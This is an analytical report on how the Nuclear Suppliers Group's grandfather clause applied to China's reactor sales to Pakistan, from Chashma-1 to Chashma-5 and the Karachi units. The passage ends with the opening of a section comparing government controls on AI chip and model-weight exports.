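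The members never defined "agreements or contracts". According to IDSA, a working group defined "exceptional cases" for the safety exception in 1993, but not this phrase. A reactor sale can involve several documents. Two governments may sign a general treaty on nuclear cooperation that lasts for decades and names no plant. They may later agree on particular reactors, and companies then sign contracts that fix the equipment, price and delivery dates. If the treaty was signed before the supplier joined and the contract after, the clause exempts the treaty but leaves open whether the reactor is also exempt.

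The wording for late joiners such as China mentions agreements but not contracts. Taken literally, a late joiner could escape the rule by signing a contract with a new customer, as long as the two governments signed nothing themselves. The drafters can hardly have intended that, so "agreements" presumably includes contracts. On that reading, a contract signed after joining is an agreement "drawn up after" adherence, and the rule applies to it even if the contract was made under an older treaty. China could reply that the sale still falls under the older, exempt treaty, and the paragraph does not settle which document counts.

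Under paragraph 4(d), suppliers should sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards even when an agreement is exempt, and they promise to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards. The drafters therefore seem to have considered the exemption temporary. They also expected deliveries under old agreements to continue after 1992, or they would not have needed to set conditions for them.

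The exemption applies only to the full-scope safeguards rule. Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, China would still have to be satisfied that a reactor sale to Pakistan would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How China came to join

China and Pakistan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 15 September 1986, and it took effect that November. IDSA reports that it has no end date. The agreement covers the "design, construction and operation" of power reactors and allows the two countries to supply each other with material and equipment. China began building Chashma-1 in 1991, according to The Express Tribune's *China to build two nuclear reactors in Pakistan* (2010). China was then outside the NSG, which had not yet adopted the full-scope safeguards rule.

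NSG members wanted China to join because it was the only major nuclear supplier outside the group. They first approached China in 1993, without success. In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, and China chose the committee. John Wolf, the US Assistant Secretary of State for Nonproliferation, later told the House Committee on International Relations that China made this choice because it was supplying Chashma-1 and the Zangger Committee did not require full-scope safeguards (*Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004).

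In April 1996 Ambassador Pasi Patokallio, who had led the group's talks with China, reported to the members that China was "adamant" in refusing to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. By 2000 Chinese officials were telling the group's chair that their export policy complied with the Guidelines, including that rule. But in 2001 a Chinese ambassador, Sha, stressed that the rule could affect "existing and potential future cooperation between China and Pakistan". He also thought the grandfather clause could cause problems.

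The following year China asked how the group treated existing contracts, and how the clause might apply to nuclear cooperation with India, where Russia was relying on it to build the Kudankulam reactors. According to the chair's report, which IDSA quotes, the group's representatives explained the clause but added that "there were differing views on whether it might apply in particular instances".

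Wolf told Congress that he chaired the NSG in the spring of 2002 and that his team reported China's question to the plenary that May. The warning about differing views therefore seems to have come from an American chair, although the United States later became a leading critic of China's interpretation.

Chinese officials asked about the clause again in Vienna in autumn 2003. Wolf took this as a sign that they were serious about joining. The members had agreed at that year's plenary in Busan, South Korea, to pursue China's membership.

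### The order of events in 2004

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. On the same day it wrote to the IAEA, which circulated the letter a week later (IAEA, *Communication of 26 January 2004 from the Permanent Mission*, 2004). Under a procedure the members adopted in 2001, a government adhered to the Guidelines before applying for membership, but China applied first and promised to follow them "once admitted into NSG". The Chinese version of the letter, which the IAEA circulated in May, does not mention Pakistan or any exempt project.

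The phrase "once admitted" mattered because the exemption depends on the date of adherence. The Arms Control Association dates China's agreement to supply Chashma-2 to 4 May 2004. The members admitted China 24 days later, on 28 May, at their plenary in Gothenburg, Sweden, as The Himalayan Times' *China joins nuclear suppliers' group* (2004) reported. IDSA gives 10 June as the date China's membership took effect. If China had adhered on 26 January, in the usual way, the Chashma-2 agreement would have come more than three months too late, and China would have needed an older one to cover the reactor.

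The timing may also show that China was unsure whether the clause exempted every later reactor under the 1986 treaty. If it had been certain, it would not have needed to finish the Chashma-2 agreement before joining. But China knew that members' views differed and may have wanted to be safe, or the negotiations may have happened to end that month.

Wolf testified on 18 May, two weeks after the agreement. He said Chashma-2 was exempt because the rule had always allowed members to complete agreements and contracts made before joining. Gary Ackerman, a Democratic congressman from New York, asked whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and was not aware that anyone had asked for it. The United States had asked China for prompt information on every foreign project that China wanted to exempt, but Wolf did not know of any reply. He thought the contract might be commercially sensitive. Ackerman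 compared China to someone who claims to have a warrant to enter a house, and said it should have to show the document.

Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, foresaw the later dispute when he warned that China might one day justify further sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted the contract's scope set out in writing, in "specific and exclusive detail", before the members admitted China. No such document seems to have become public. Wolf expected China to cause fewer difficulties than Russia, because protecting supply relationships was "not an issue for China".

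After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports in its own regulations, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Because it had accepted the rule, it later had to argue that its sales to Pakistan were exempt.

### Two more reactors

On 10 April 2005, less than a year after China joined the NSG, Pakistani officials announced that China would supply two more 300-megawatt reactors within ten years. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Asian Export Control Observer* (2005) reported the announcement and the Chinese response. Premier Wen Jiabao said that nuclear cooperation with Pakistan complied fully with the NPT and was subject to IAEA safeguards. That did not show that the deal complied with NSG rules, because the NPT does not require suppliers to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Other Chinese officials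 insisted that the new agreement was also consistent with China's NSG commitments.

The *Observer* had spoken to a Chinese official that month. It predicted that China would try to connect the new reactors to its existing Chashma agreements, and doubted that the other members would accept this. Apparently no member had yet formally objected.

IDSA points out that the announcement came three months before the United States and India made their nuclear plans public, so the Chinese offer cannot have begun as a reply to them. Sharad Joshi, who studied the deal in 2011 for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that the preparations had begun earlier, but thought China had waited until the NSG exempted India before going ahead openly.

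Meanwhile China denied that there was a deal. Joshi describes a leaked American cable from 2006 in which a Chinese foreign ministry official called reports of an agreement on two reactors baseless and promised that China would abide by its NSG obligations. But by February 2010 the two sides had agreed on financing. The Express Tribune's *China firms join controversial nuclear push* (2010) reports that two Chinese companies signed a contract in Shanghai on 8 June to work together on building Chashma-3 and Chashma-4.

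On 21 September 2010, Jiang Yu, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the project was "based on an agreement signed between the two countries in 2003". Her comments, reported in the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Beijing confirms plan for 2 N-reactors*, suggested that China saw no need to ask for the NSG's approval. A diplomat later told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that China had argued to the other members that Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 "came under the agreement that was grandfathered" when China joined the group in 2004.

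Other writers name different documents. Vishwanathan, in *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, wrote in 2012 that the claim rested on a 1991 agreement. Patil (2015) described the 1986 treaty as the continuing basis for cooperation and dated a general agreement on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 to 2009. The possible documents are therefore:

| Date | Document | Before China joined? | Known scope |
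|---|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Cooperation treaty | Yes | Power reactors in general, with no end date |
| 1991 | Agreement behind Chashma-1 | Yes | Chashma-1; Vishwanathan also applies it to Chashma-3 and -4 |
| 2003 | Agreement on nuclear power | Yes | Text not public |
| May 2004 | Agreement on Chashma-2 | Yes, by 24 days | One reactor |
| April 2005 | Deal that Pakistan announced | No | Two more reactors |
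| 2009 | General agreement | No | Chashma-3 and -4 |
| February 2010 | Financing agreement | No | Chashma-3 and -4 |
| June 2010 | Contract between two Chinese companies | No | Building Chashma-3 and -4 |

### The case for the exemption

China has a serious textual argument, and a better one than Russia had over Tarapur. If only contracts counted, the drafters would not have needed the word "agreements" as well. The 1986 treaty is plainly an agreement. China and Pakistan signed it almost 18 years before China joined the NSG, and it expressly covers the construction of power reactors.

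IDSA also thinks the history of China's admission makes it very unlikely that China promised to end all future cooperation with a Pakistan that rejected full-scope safeguards. The members had been asking China to join for a decade, and China used this strong bargaining position to postpone its adherence until they admitted it. It had also clearly warned them in 2001 that the full-scope safeguards rule could affect its future cooperation with Pakistan. They replied that views on the clause differed, and then admitted China without settling the question.

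At least one member government, Germany's, may have accepted the Chinese position. In the rough translation that IDSA gives, its June 2011 answer to a parliamentary question refers to the 2003 agreement and concludes that China was not violating the Guidelines. The translation leaves unclear whether this was Germany's own view or its summary of China's.

Ambassador Sha's 2001 warning weakens the argument from history. If the 1986 treaty had exempted every future reactor, the full-scope safeguards rule could not have affected later sales to Pakistan, and Sha would have had little to worry about. His warning suggests that China did not then think the treaty was enough to exempt those sales, or at least did not expect the group's members to agree that it was.

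### The case against the exemption

The American case depends less on the wording of the clause than on what China told the members when it joined. Condoleezza Rice, then US Secretary of State, described this in a written answer of April 2006, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006). China had disclosed that it would continue to cooperate with Pakistan under the grandfather clause. The cooperation would include:

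- support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2 throughout their working lives
- heavy water and safety services for the nuclear power plant at Karachi
- fuel and safety services for two research reactors at PINSTECH, a Pakistani research institute

Rice said that China would need every other member's agreement to supply any more reactors, and that the United States knew of no plans to do so.

In *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), Hibbs similarly wrote that China had told the members its agreement with Pakistan allowed it to export Chashma-2, small research reactors and fuel for them. He went further in *Moving forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), reporting that, according to people present in 2004, China had listed the goods it was committed to supply and had said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond the first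 two.

If this is right, China's claim is weak even on a generous reading of paragraph 4(c). Any of the group's 40 members could have kept China out if China had claimed an unlimited right to supply Pakistan. They let it in after it had described a limited exemption, so it could hardly rely on a wider one later without going back on what it had told them. The State Department argued along these lines. In June 2010 it said the new reactors appeared to go beyond the cooperation that the group had exempted when it approved China's membership, according to The Washington Times (2010). In March 2011 Robert Blake, an Assistant Secretary of State, called them "inconsistent" with the commitments China had made on joining.

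The evidence for the 2004 disclosure is good but weaker than the number of accounts suggests. Joshi relied on Hibbs, and Vishwanathan repeated Rice's list almost word for word, so the evidence comes only from Rice and from Hibbs's unnamed informants. Rice's answer is detailed, and she gave it four years before the dispute became public. But she was then asking Congress to support nuclear trade with India, and it suited her to assure senators that China would not respond by selling more reactors to Pakistan. She also wrote that the cooperation "would include" the listed supplies, so the list may not have been complete.

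Hibbs's informants add that China ruled out further power reactors, although saying it does not intend to sell more falls short of a promise never to do so. The two accounts also differ over research reactors, since Rice mentioned only fuel and services for two existing ones.

Russia's conduct supports the critics. Russia relied on the clause for its two reactors at Kudankulam but accepted that the Guidelines restricted further sales to India. It therefore treated the clause as covering particular reactors, not all later cooperation with the same customer. Russia's practice does not bind other members, but it was the closest precedent.

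According to Vishwanathan, the members agreed by consensus in 2006 that a government claiming the exemption must support its claim with documents, such as commercial contracts with the buyer. China was a member by then and could have blocked the decision. A supply contract for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 from before 2004 would have met this requirement, but none is known. Paragraph 4(c) in the 2016 edition contains no such requirement. The members may have kept the requirement as an unpublished understanding, as they did with their definition of "exceptional cases".

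### How far each reading would reach

If a general cooperation treaty is enough to exempt a sale, the rule requiring full-scope safeguards would never apply to Chinese power reactors for Pakistan, because the 1986 treaty has no end date. It would cover a reactor sold in 2060 as well as one sold in 2010. Other governments could sign open-ended treaties with their customers shortly before joining the group, so that the rule applied only to customers they did not yet have. The promise in paragraph 4(d) to seek full-scope safeguards as early as possible would mean little, because the supplier could keep selling whether or not the buyer accepted them.

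The order of events would fit this method. China asked about the clause in 2002, signed a nuclear power agreement with Pakistan in 2003 and applied for membership in January 2004. But China had other reasons to sign agreements with a close ally, so the sequence alone does not prove that it was preparing an exemption.

If only contracts count, Chashma-2 is exempt by 24 days, but Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 are not, because their known financing and construction deals date from 2010. This reading is clear and easy to check, but it leaves out the word "agreements". It is also narrower than what the United States accepted, because Rice did not object to lifetime fuel supplies for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2, for which China may have to sign new contracts over several decades.

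A reading between these two seems better, in which the clause exempts plants that a government had committed to supply before it joined, along with the fuel and services those plants need. "Agreements" then has a meaning of its own, because a government can promise a reactor before the companies have settled the price. This reading also fits Rice's list and Russia's conduct over Kudankulam, and under it the exemption would end when those plants close.

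| What counts under paragraph 4(c) | Chashma-2 | New fuel contracts for Chashma-1 and -2 | Chashma-3 and -4 | A new reactor in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cooperation treaty | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A commitment to a particular plant | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if China had committed to them before joining | Not exempt without an earlier commitment |
| A contract | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

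### The missing documents

On the middle reading, whether Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 were exempt depends on the 2003 agreement, whose text is not public. If the agreement committed China to build two more reactors at Chashma, China's reading of the clause was sound, and the only objection would be to what China told the members in 2004. If the agreement only provided for cooperation on nuclear power, it added little to the 1986 treaty.

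The hints are mixed. China cited the 2003 agreement rather than the older treaty, perhaps because the later text was more specific. But Jiang described it only as an agreement on nuclear power cooperation. It might even have covered only Chashma-2, on which the two governments completed their agreement the following May.

The 2006 cable also counts against China. If the official was telling the truth, there was no agreement on two more reactors in 2006, so the 2003 text cannot have contained one. The official may instead have been misleading the Americans, in which case China was hiding from a fellow member the deal it later claimed was exempt. More charitably, the official may have meant only that nobody had yet signed a supply contract.

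A planning document from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which IDSA quotes, adds to the doubt. The commission expected Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 to help "unshackle the Nuclear Supplier Group's embargos on Pakistan", which is an odd benefit to expect from a sale that the group's rules already allowed. However, the commission also hoped that other suppliers would follow China's example, so it may have meant the restrictions on them.

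The second missing text is China's 2004 declaration to the members. It would show whether the list was complete and whether China gave up further sales or just didn't list them. The members presumably have a record of the declaration, but their meetings are confidential.

Vishwanathan, citing Hibbs, writes that China cited another declaration in mid-2011. It told the group that in 2004 it had declared to the IAEA, under its Additional Protocol, the reactors it intended to export to Pakistan. Such a declaration could show that China planned the exports before it joined the group, but outsiders cannot check this because the IAEA keeps these declarations confidential. Even if China did inform the IAEA, an intention to export is weaker than an agreement to do so. The suppliers deciding whether to admit China also would not have seen the declaration.

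On the public evidence, the critics have the better case. The only reading that clearly exempts these reactors would also exempt every later reactor, and the most detailed account of China's disclosure does not mention them. But the case depends on documents that have to come from China. The members could most easily have demanded them in the spring of 2004, when any one member could still have blocked China's admission until it produced them, because once China joined, it could block any finding against itself.

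## How the other members responded and what China built next

China could build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 without the other members' approval. Those members could ask China for evidence, offer it something in return for limits on later sales, or drop the matter. Between 2010 and 2012 they mostly asked for evidence, and they never agreed on what to offer.

### Questions at Christchurch, June 2010

The first Chinese confirmation came in March 2010 at a trade exhibition in Beijing. Hibbs saw a display panel there on which a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state-owned reactor builder, listed two more reactors at Chashma among its projects. Until then, he recalled in Arms Control Wonk, there had been only rumours and unconfirmed statements from Pakistani officials. The Washington Times reported that CNNC later removed a notice about the February financing agreement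 from its website.

The sale was not on the agenda when the members met in Christchurch that June, but ten of them asked China to explain it. Chinese officials read a short statement promising that all current and future nuclear trade would comply with China's commitments to the NPT and the NSG. They did not confirm the sale. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that this left China free to choose a justification later, or to postpone the reactors indefinitely. *Zardari in Beijing* (Pant, 2010) reported that the members' public statement merely reiterated "the value of ongoing consultation and transparency".

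The American position hardened over the summer. In June the United States told the members that it would object to a grandfather claim and that China should ask for an exemption, as the United States had done for India. In July, according to the International Herald Tribune's *China Can't Break the Rules* (2010), the State Department told members of Congress that it would also oppose an exemption. China could now expect an American objection either way, so it had little reason to seek an exemption, which the United States could veto.

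In September China cited its 2003 agreement with Pakistan, but the United States still wanted the group to discuss the sale. Meier's *Germany Opposes United States on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* reports that Robert Blake called the reactors inconsistent with China's commitments on 18 March 2011, and that on 23 March a State Department official said the NSG was "the appropriate venue" for such concerns.

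### Germany's answer to parliament

Germany publicly disagreed with the United States. Uta Zapf and other Social Democrats in the German parliament asked the government whether the sale was compatible with the Guidelines, and the foreign ministry replied on 9 June 2011, two weeks before the next plenary. The original text of the reply, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Non-Proliferation und nuklearen Exportkontrolle* (2011), is clearer than the translation IDSA used.

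In its reply, the German government cited China's declaration of 21 September 2010 for the statement that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan underlies the two reactors. It then called the project an *Altfall*, an old case, and said China could therefore supply it without violating the Guidelines. It did not put these conclusions in the verb form that German uses to report a claim without endorsing it. When the next question asked directly whether it shared China's assessment, the government referred to the same answer. Germany thus accepted China's legal position, but relied on China's own account of the 2003 agreement.

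The government was less forthcoming about what China had said when it joined in 2004. Zapf's group asked whether China had told the other members then of an agreement to supply further reactors. The government replied only that China had commented on "existing supply contracts" and that the members had agreed to keep this confidential. It offered to brief the responsible parliamentary committees on the details. It also said that, given China's explanations, the NSG did not need to consider the sale separately.

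In *Condoleezza Rice and Germany on the Sino-Pakistan Deal*, Hibbs (2011) found this hard to reconcile with what people present in 2004 had told him. He argued that if China had proved its case, the other members would have accepted it too. Meier presumed that Germany thought the sale could not be stopped and did not want to harm its trade with China. The trade motive is plausible, but Meier offered no direct evidence for it. Zapf called the government's behaviour "reckless". In the same reply, the government listed Pakistan among four countries barred from nuclear supplies, alongside North Korea, Iran and Israel. It therefore accepted an exception for China's existing business without opening Pakistan to German companies.

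### Noordwijk and Seattle

At Noordwijk on 23 and 24 June 2011, the United States and several European governments expressed concern and asked China for more information. China replied briefly that the older agreement covered both reactors. A diplomat who attended told Dawn that this was as far as the Chinese felt they needed to go. In their public statement, the members announced the new rule on enrichment and reprocessing but did not mention Chashma.

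Some Indian reports treated this silence as consent. domain-b's *NSG clears Sino-Pak n-deal* (2011) reported that the group had accepted China's word and that nobody had questioned it. The diplomats' accounts contradict this. Hibbs wrote that the members did not agree on whether the clause covered the sale, and that "it wasn't even close". The group could not have cleared the sale in any case, because it does not decide on individual exports.

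The members discussed the claim again in Seattle in June 2012 and again failed to agree, according to Vishwanathan. By then there were reports of plans for two more Chinese reactors, at Karachi.

### The options

Before the Christchurch meeting, some members thought leaving China's grandfather claim unchallenged would do the least damage, because it would avoid a long argument about the group's rules and Chinese pressure on individual governments to support an exemption. Hibbs warned, however, that the claim might not be credible.

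At Noordwijk a diplomat suggested accepting China's claim if China said that Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 were the last reactors it would supply without the group's approval. The diplomat thought this was possibly "a price worth paying". The members would have dropped their objection to two small reactors they could not stop, in exchange for China giving up a reading of the clause that would exempt every later reactor too. China had no need to accept, because nobody could penalize it for refusing.

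Any other member could have vetoed an exemption, whereas China's grandfather claim needed nobody's consent. McGoldrick wanted the members to press China unanimously to request an exemption and then to refuse it because of Pakistan's record. This would have upheld the full-scope safeguards rule, but China could expect the refusal and had no reason to ask.

In *The Breach* (2010), Hibbs argued that the United States should ask China and Pakistan for a significant contribution to non-proliferation in exchange for the sale. One possibility was for Pakistan to stop blocking the start of negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. A more modest one was for China to help Pakistan guard its nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment suggested a moratorium on nuclear tests as another possible condition.

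In a 2011 interview quoted by IDSA, Pakistan's ambassador to the Geneva talks, Zamir Akram, said that Pakistan would enter the negotiations if it received an exemption like India's. But Pakistan had less to offer than India, which had agreed to open eight more power reactors to inspectors. All of Pakistan's significant uninspected plants were military, and it was unlikely to open those. An exemption would also have contradicted the final document of the May 2010 NPT review conference, in which the parties agreed that new supply should require full-scope safeguards.

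In *Working With China at NSG* (The Diplomat, 2011), Matthew Ferraro, a law student at Stanford, proposed that the group grant the sale an exemption that China had not requested. The group would announce its approval in a public statement that stressed IAEA inspection of the reactors. Ferraro hoped this would show China that the group treated its members equally, so that China would submit later sales for approval. But every member, including the United States, would have had to agree to the statement. China had already promised the inspections, so the group would have gained only the hope that China would submit those later sales.

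The members could also have objected formally by calling a special plenary, as they did over Tarapur, but they do not seem to have done so. The objections of 32 governments had not stopped Russia's shipment to Tarapur. Over Chashma, only ten had asked for an explanation at Christchurch, and Germany had accepted the Chinese position. Other governments may have been opposed without asking for an explanation, but a special plenary might still have shown that China faced less opposition than Russia had.

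### Criteria for countries outside the NPT

*A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan* (Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich, 2011) proposed replacing arguments about particular countries with general conditions that any country without full-scope safeguards could meet to qualify for civil nuclear trade. China's current and later sales to Pakistan would then go through the group.

Toby Dalton set out the conditions to a panel of Chinese experts later that year, at a seminar summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Pakistan would have to:

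- take the same steps as India, including declaring its civil plants to the IAEA, bringing an Additional Protocol into force, continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and not exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology
- join the international convention against nuclear terrorism and follow IAEA advice on guarding nuclear material
- accept international reviews of the safety of its plants
- show restraint in making material for weapons
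- do more against terrorist groups operating outside its borders

Dalton also wanted China to suspend construction in Pakistan until safety and security improved. The Fukushima accident that March had led China to pause its own building programme, and he thought the same caution should apply abroad. One of the Chinese experts answered that an accident was unlikely because China had a perfect safety record. Another suggested that the United States should lead by example and introduce the criteria in layers, so that countries could comply more easily.

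The proposal would have answered the Chinese complaint that India had received special treatment. But Pakistan did not need to qualify, because China was already selling it reactors without conditions. Dalton himself acknowledged that Pakistan's growing plutonium production made restraint unlikely. The German government told parliament in June 2011 that Pakistan had earlier asked individual members for an exemption but had not pursued the request.

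To give China a reason to cooperate, Dalton and colleagues proposed letting it license foreign reactor technology for use in its own exports. They expected a large export business to be worth more to China than two reactors for Pakistan. But the members would have had to agree on the criteria first. Hibbs reports that at a workshop in Brussels in May 2011, attended by officials from 30 member governments, some participants thought halting a small amount of trade didn't justify the effort of negotiating.

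### Why objecting was costly

The United States was the natural government to lead the opposition, but it had persuaded the group to exempt India two years earlier. China could have blocked that exemption but had not. Diplomats from other member governments said China expected the favour returned, or at least a "face saver". Hibbs thought this expectation reasonable, since the United States had changed the rules first.

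In 2010 the United States also wanted China to support UN sanctions on Iran, put more pressure on North Korea and let its currency rise. Two reactors of about 300 megawatts each, which IAEA inspectors would visit, were a small issue by comparison.

The members also feared that China would leave the group if they pressed it too hard. China had more than 60 per cent of the world's reactors under construction, and its companies were preparing to export equipment to developing countries. Outside the group, China would no longer have to consult before selling a dual-use item that another member had refused to export. Hibbs described a risk that, in the worst case, China would become the centre of a nuclear black market. Neither he nor the diplomats reported that China had threatened to leave.

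The fear was reasonable, but it also gave China an advantage. The more reactors China built, the more the other members would lose if it left, and the less they would want to challenge it.

### Uranium and reactor designs

The other members had some leverage over China. China needed to import uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan to keep expanding its nuclear power programme. It also depended on companies in France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States to build reactors at home, and needed foreign designers' permission to export some of them.

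Licensing had already affected China's trade with Pakistan. Pakistan's 2005 energy plan included two 600-megawatt reactors, but in 2006 China said it could not supply them because of intellectual property rights, according to IDSA. Pakistan dropped them from the plan. The obstacle was commercial, but it showed that foreign control over a design could stop a sale that the Guidelines might not stop.

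Using this leverage over Chashma would have been much harder, and no member appears to have tried. Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 were small reactors of an older Chinese design, and China could fuel them with its own uranium. The members would therefore have had to threaten China's domestic programme, at the expense of their own mining and engineering companies. If Canada had withheld uranium and Kazakhstan had not, Canada would have lost the business and China would still have got its fuel.

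The leverage also shrank as China developed its own reactor designs. In 2006 China offered Pakistan 1,000-megawatt reactors of its own design in place of the 600-megawatt ones. The reactors it later built at Karachi were the first exports of CNNC's Hualong One design. By then, the offer of foreign licences that Dalton and colleagues had recommended would have been worth much less.

### Whether the exemption for India caused the sales

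The two reactors were announced in April 2005, before the United States and India made their plans public that July. China probably did not hear of those plans early, since IDSA notes that even senior members of Congress knew nothing of them. Pakistan also needed the electricity, so it would have wanted more reactors even without India's deal.

IDSA concludes that all of China's sales were unrelated to the American deal, which is a broader claim than the dates support. The dates show when China first made the offer, but not why almost five years passed before China and Pakistan agreed on financing in February 2010, or why China told the United States in 2006 that no deal existed. Hibbs says Pakistan had been asking for the reactors since 2004 and China held back until American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were about to sell to India.

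The financing agreement came 17 months after the group exempted India. This fits Hibbs's account, though ordinary negotiations over money could also have taken years. Most likely, China already wanted to sell the reactors before the Indian deal, and the deal made the sale easier. It gave China an argument about equal treatment and made it harder for the United States, the government most likely to object, to do so. Without the deal, China might still have claimed that the reactors were exempt, but it would have faced a stronger American protest.

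### Karachi and Chashma-5

Vishwanathan had warned in 2012 that China would probably use the same justification at Karachi. In October 2013 India's foreign secretary, Sujata Singh, called the planned reactors there "a matter of concern". The following month IDSA predicted that some members would contest the sale, but that the group would reach no consensus and the sale would go through. Patil wrote in 2015 that this had apparently happened.

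China said little about the projects until February 2015, when Wang Xiaotao, a vice-minister at its planning agency, said China had helped Pakistan build six reactors with a total capacity of 3,400 megawatts. The six included the two 1,100-megawatt reactors still under construction at Karachi, for which China was providing $6.5 billion, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

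In 2016 the Arms Control Association gave China a failing grade for its nuclear export controls because of these sales. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and in accordance with the NSG's "principles". She did not name an agreement that covered Karachi. The association reported that China traced its reactor exports to a contract negotiated in 2003. If China meant this to include Karachi, the claim is even weaker than for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, because in 2006 the two governments were still discussing which large reactors China could supply.

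Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion agreement with China for Chashma-5 in June 2023, 19 years after China joined the group. Pakistan's nuclear regulator licensed construction on 26 December 2024, and workers poured the first concrete four days later. World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reported that workers lifted the inner dome of the containment building into place on 10 November 2026. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said at the ceremony that the work was ahead of schedule.

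| Reactors | Capacity of each | Main date | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 300 MW | Contract signed in 1991 | Operating |
| Chashma-2 | 300 MW | Agreement in May 2004 | Operating |
| Chashma-3 and -4 | 320 MW | Financing agreed in February 2010 | Operating |
| Karachi-2 and -3 | 1,100 MW | China gave details in February 2015 | Operating |
| Chashma-5 | 1,200 MW | Agreement in June 2023 | Under construction; first power due in September 2030 |

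The four operating reactors that China supplied after Chashma-2 have a combined capacity of 2,840 megawatts, almost five times that of the first two. Chashma-5 will raise the total to 4,040 megawatts. Nothing in World Nuclear News's account suggests that China asked the NSG for an exemption, and China does not seem to have offered a new public justification for Chashma-5. Chashma-5 is a Hualong One reactor with a design life of 60 years, so it may need fuel and parts until about 2090.

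### How much harm the sales did

McGoldrick thought the Chashma sales threatened to make the full-scope safeguards rule meaningless. NPT parties had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, but India and Pakistan could now buy reactors without doing so. The American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), a research institute in Washington, warned in 2013 that the next sale might start the group's slide into "dangerous irrelevance". Officials and experts at the Brussels workshop had also expected the group's credibility to suffer unless China and the other members reached some agreement, which they did not do.

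Other participants at the same workshop saw less at stake because the trade was small and the reactors were to be under safeguards. In 2011 the IAEA approved inspection arrangements for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, according to World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal*. These arrangements let inspectors check whether anyone diverts nuclear material from the two plants. Inspectors cannot enter Pakistan's weapons plants, which was also true before the sales.

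Later events support parts of both judgements. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had hoped that other suppliers would follow China's example. By November 2026 Pakistan had six operating power reactors, providing about 17 per cent of its electricity, and all six were Chinese. The rule therefore seems to have kept other suppliers out of Pakistan, which suggests it was not meaningless. China also remained in the group. The Arms Control Association, despite the failing grade, acknowledged that China had taken significant steps to strengthen its export controls.

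The critics were right about the grandfather clause. In 2011 a diplomat could still hope that Chashma-4 would be the last reactor China supplied without approval, but China has since agreed to supply three larger ones. It has faced no visible penalty for any of them. The clause has worked as a permanent exemption for China's sales to Pakistan, which the members never agreed to grant. In 2015 Patil urged the members to define the clause's limits as soon as possible, but China would have to consent to any definition.

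## How governments coordinate controls on AI exports today

Governments restrict AI exports mainly through their own laws, and the United States sets most of the rules. Some of its allies have adopted matching controls, partly by agreement and partly under American pressure. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime most relevant to AI exports, but it has played little part since 2022 because its members cannot agree on what to add to its lists.

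### The goods and their suppliers

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, often thousands of them in one data centre. A government that wants to limit another country's AI can restrict the chips, the machines that make them, the rental of chips in data centres abroad, or the weights of trained models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips.

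| Export | Main suppliers | American controls on sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American designers such as Nvidia and AMD, factories in Taiwan, memory makers in South Korea | Licence required; officials presume refusal for the most powerful chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States, South Korea | Licence required for advanced equipment, including some made abroad |
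| Remote use of chips | Data centre operators in many countries | Licence required for chips going to centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |
| Model weights | AI developers | Dedicated control removed on 19 November 2026 |

Supply is most concentrated in lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced AI chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the Netherlands refuses to export one, no other country can undercut it. For many other types of chipmaking equipment, American, Dutch and Japanese companies compete, so a buyer refused by one government can sometimes order from another country.

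### Which governments can refuse a sale

A government can refuse a licence only if its law requires one. CSIS compared these powers as they stood in early 2025:

| What the law can restrict | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including goods that no regime lists | Yes, including goods that no regime lists |
| Sales to named buyers | Yes, including Chinese AI and chip companies | EU states only through sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in fewer cases |
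| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and advanced chip production in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Help from citizens and companies | Weapons of mass destruction and advanced chip production in China | Only weapons of mass destruction |

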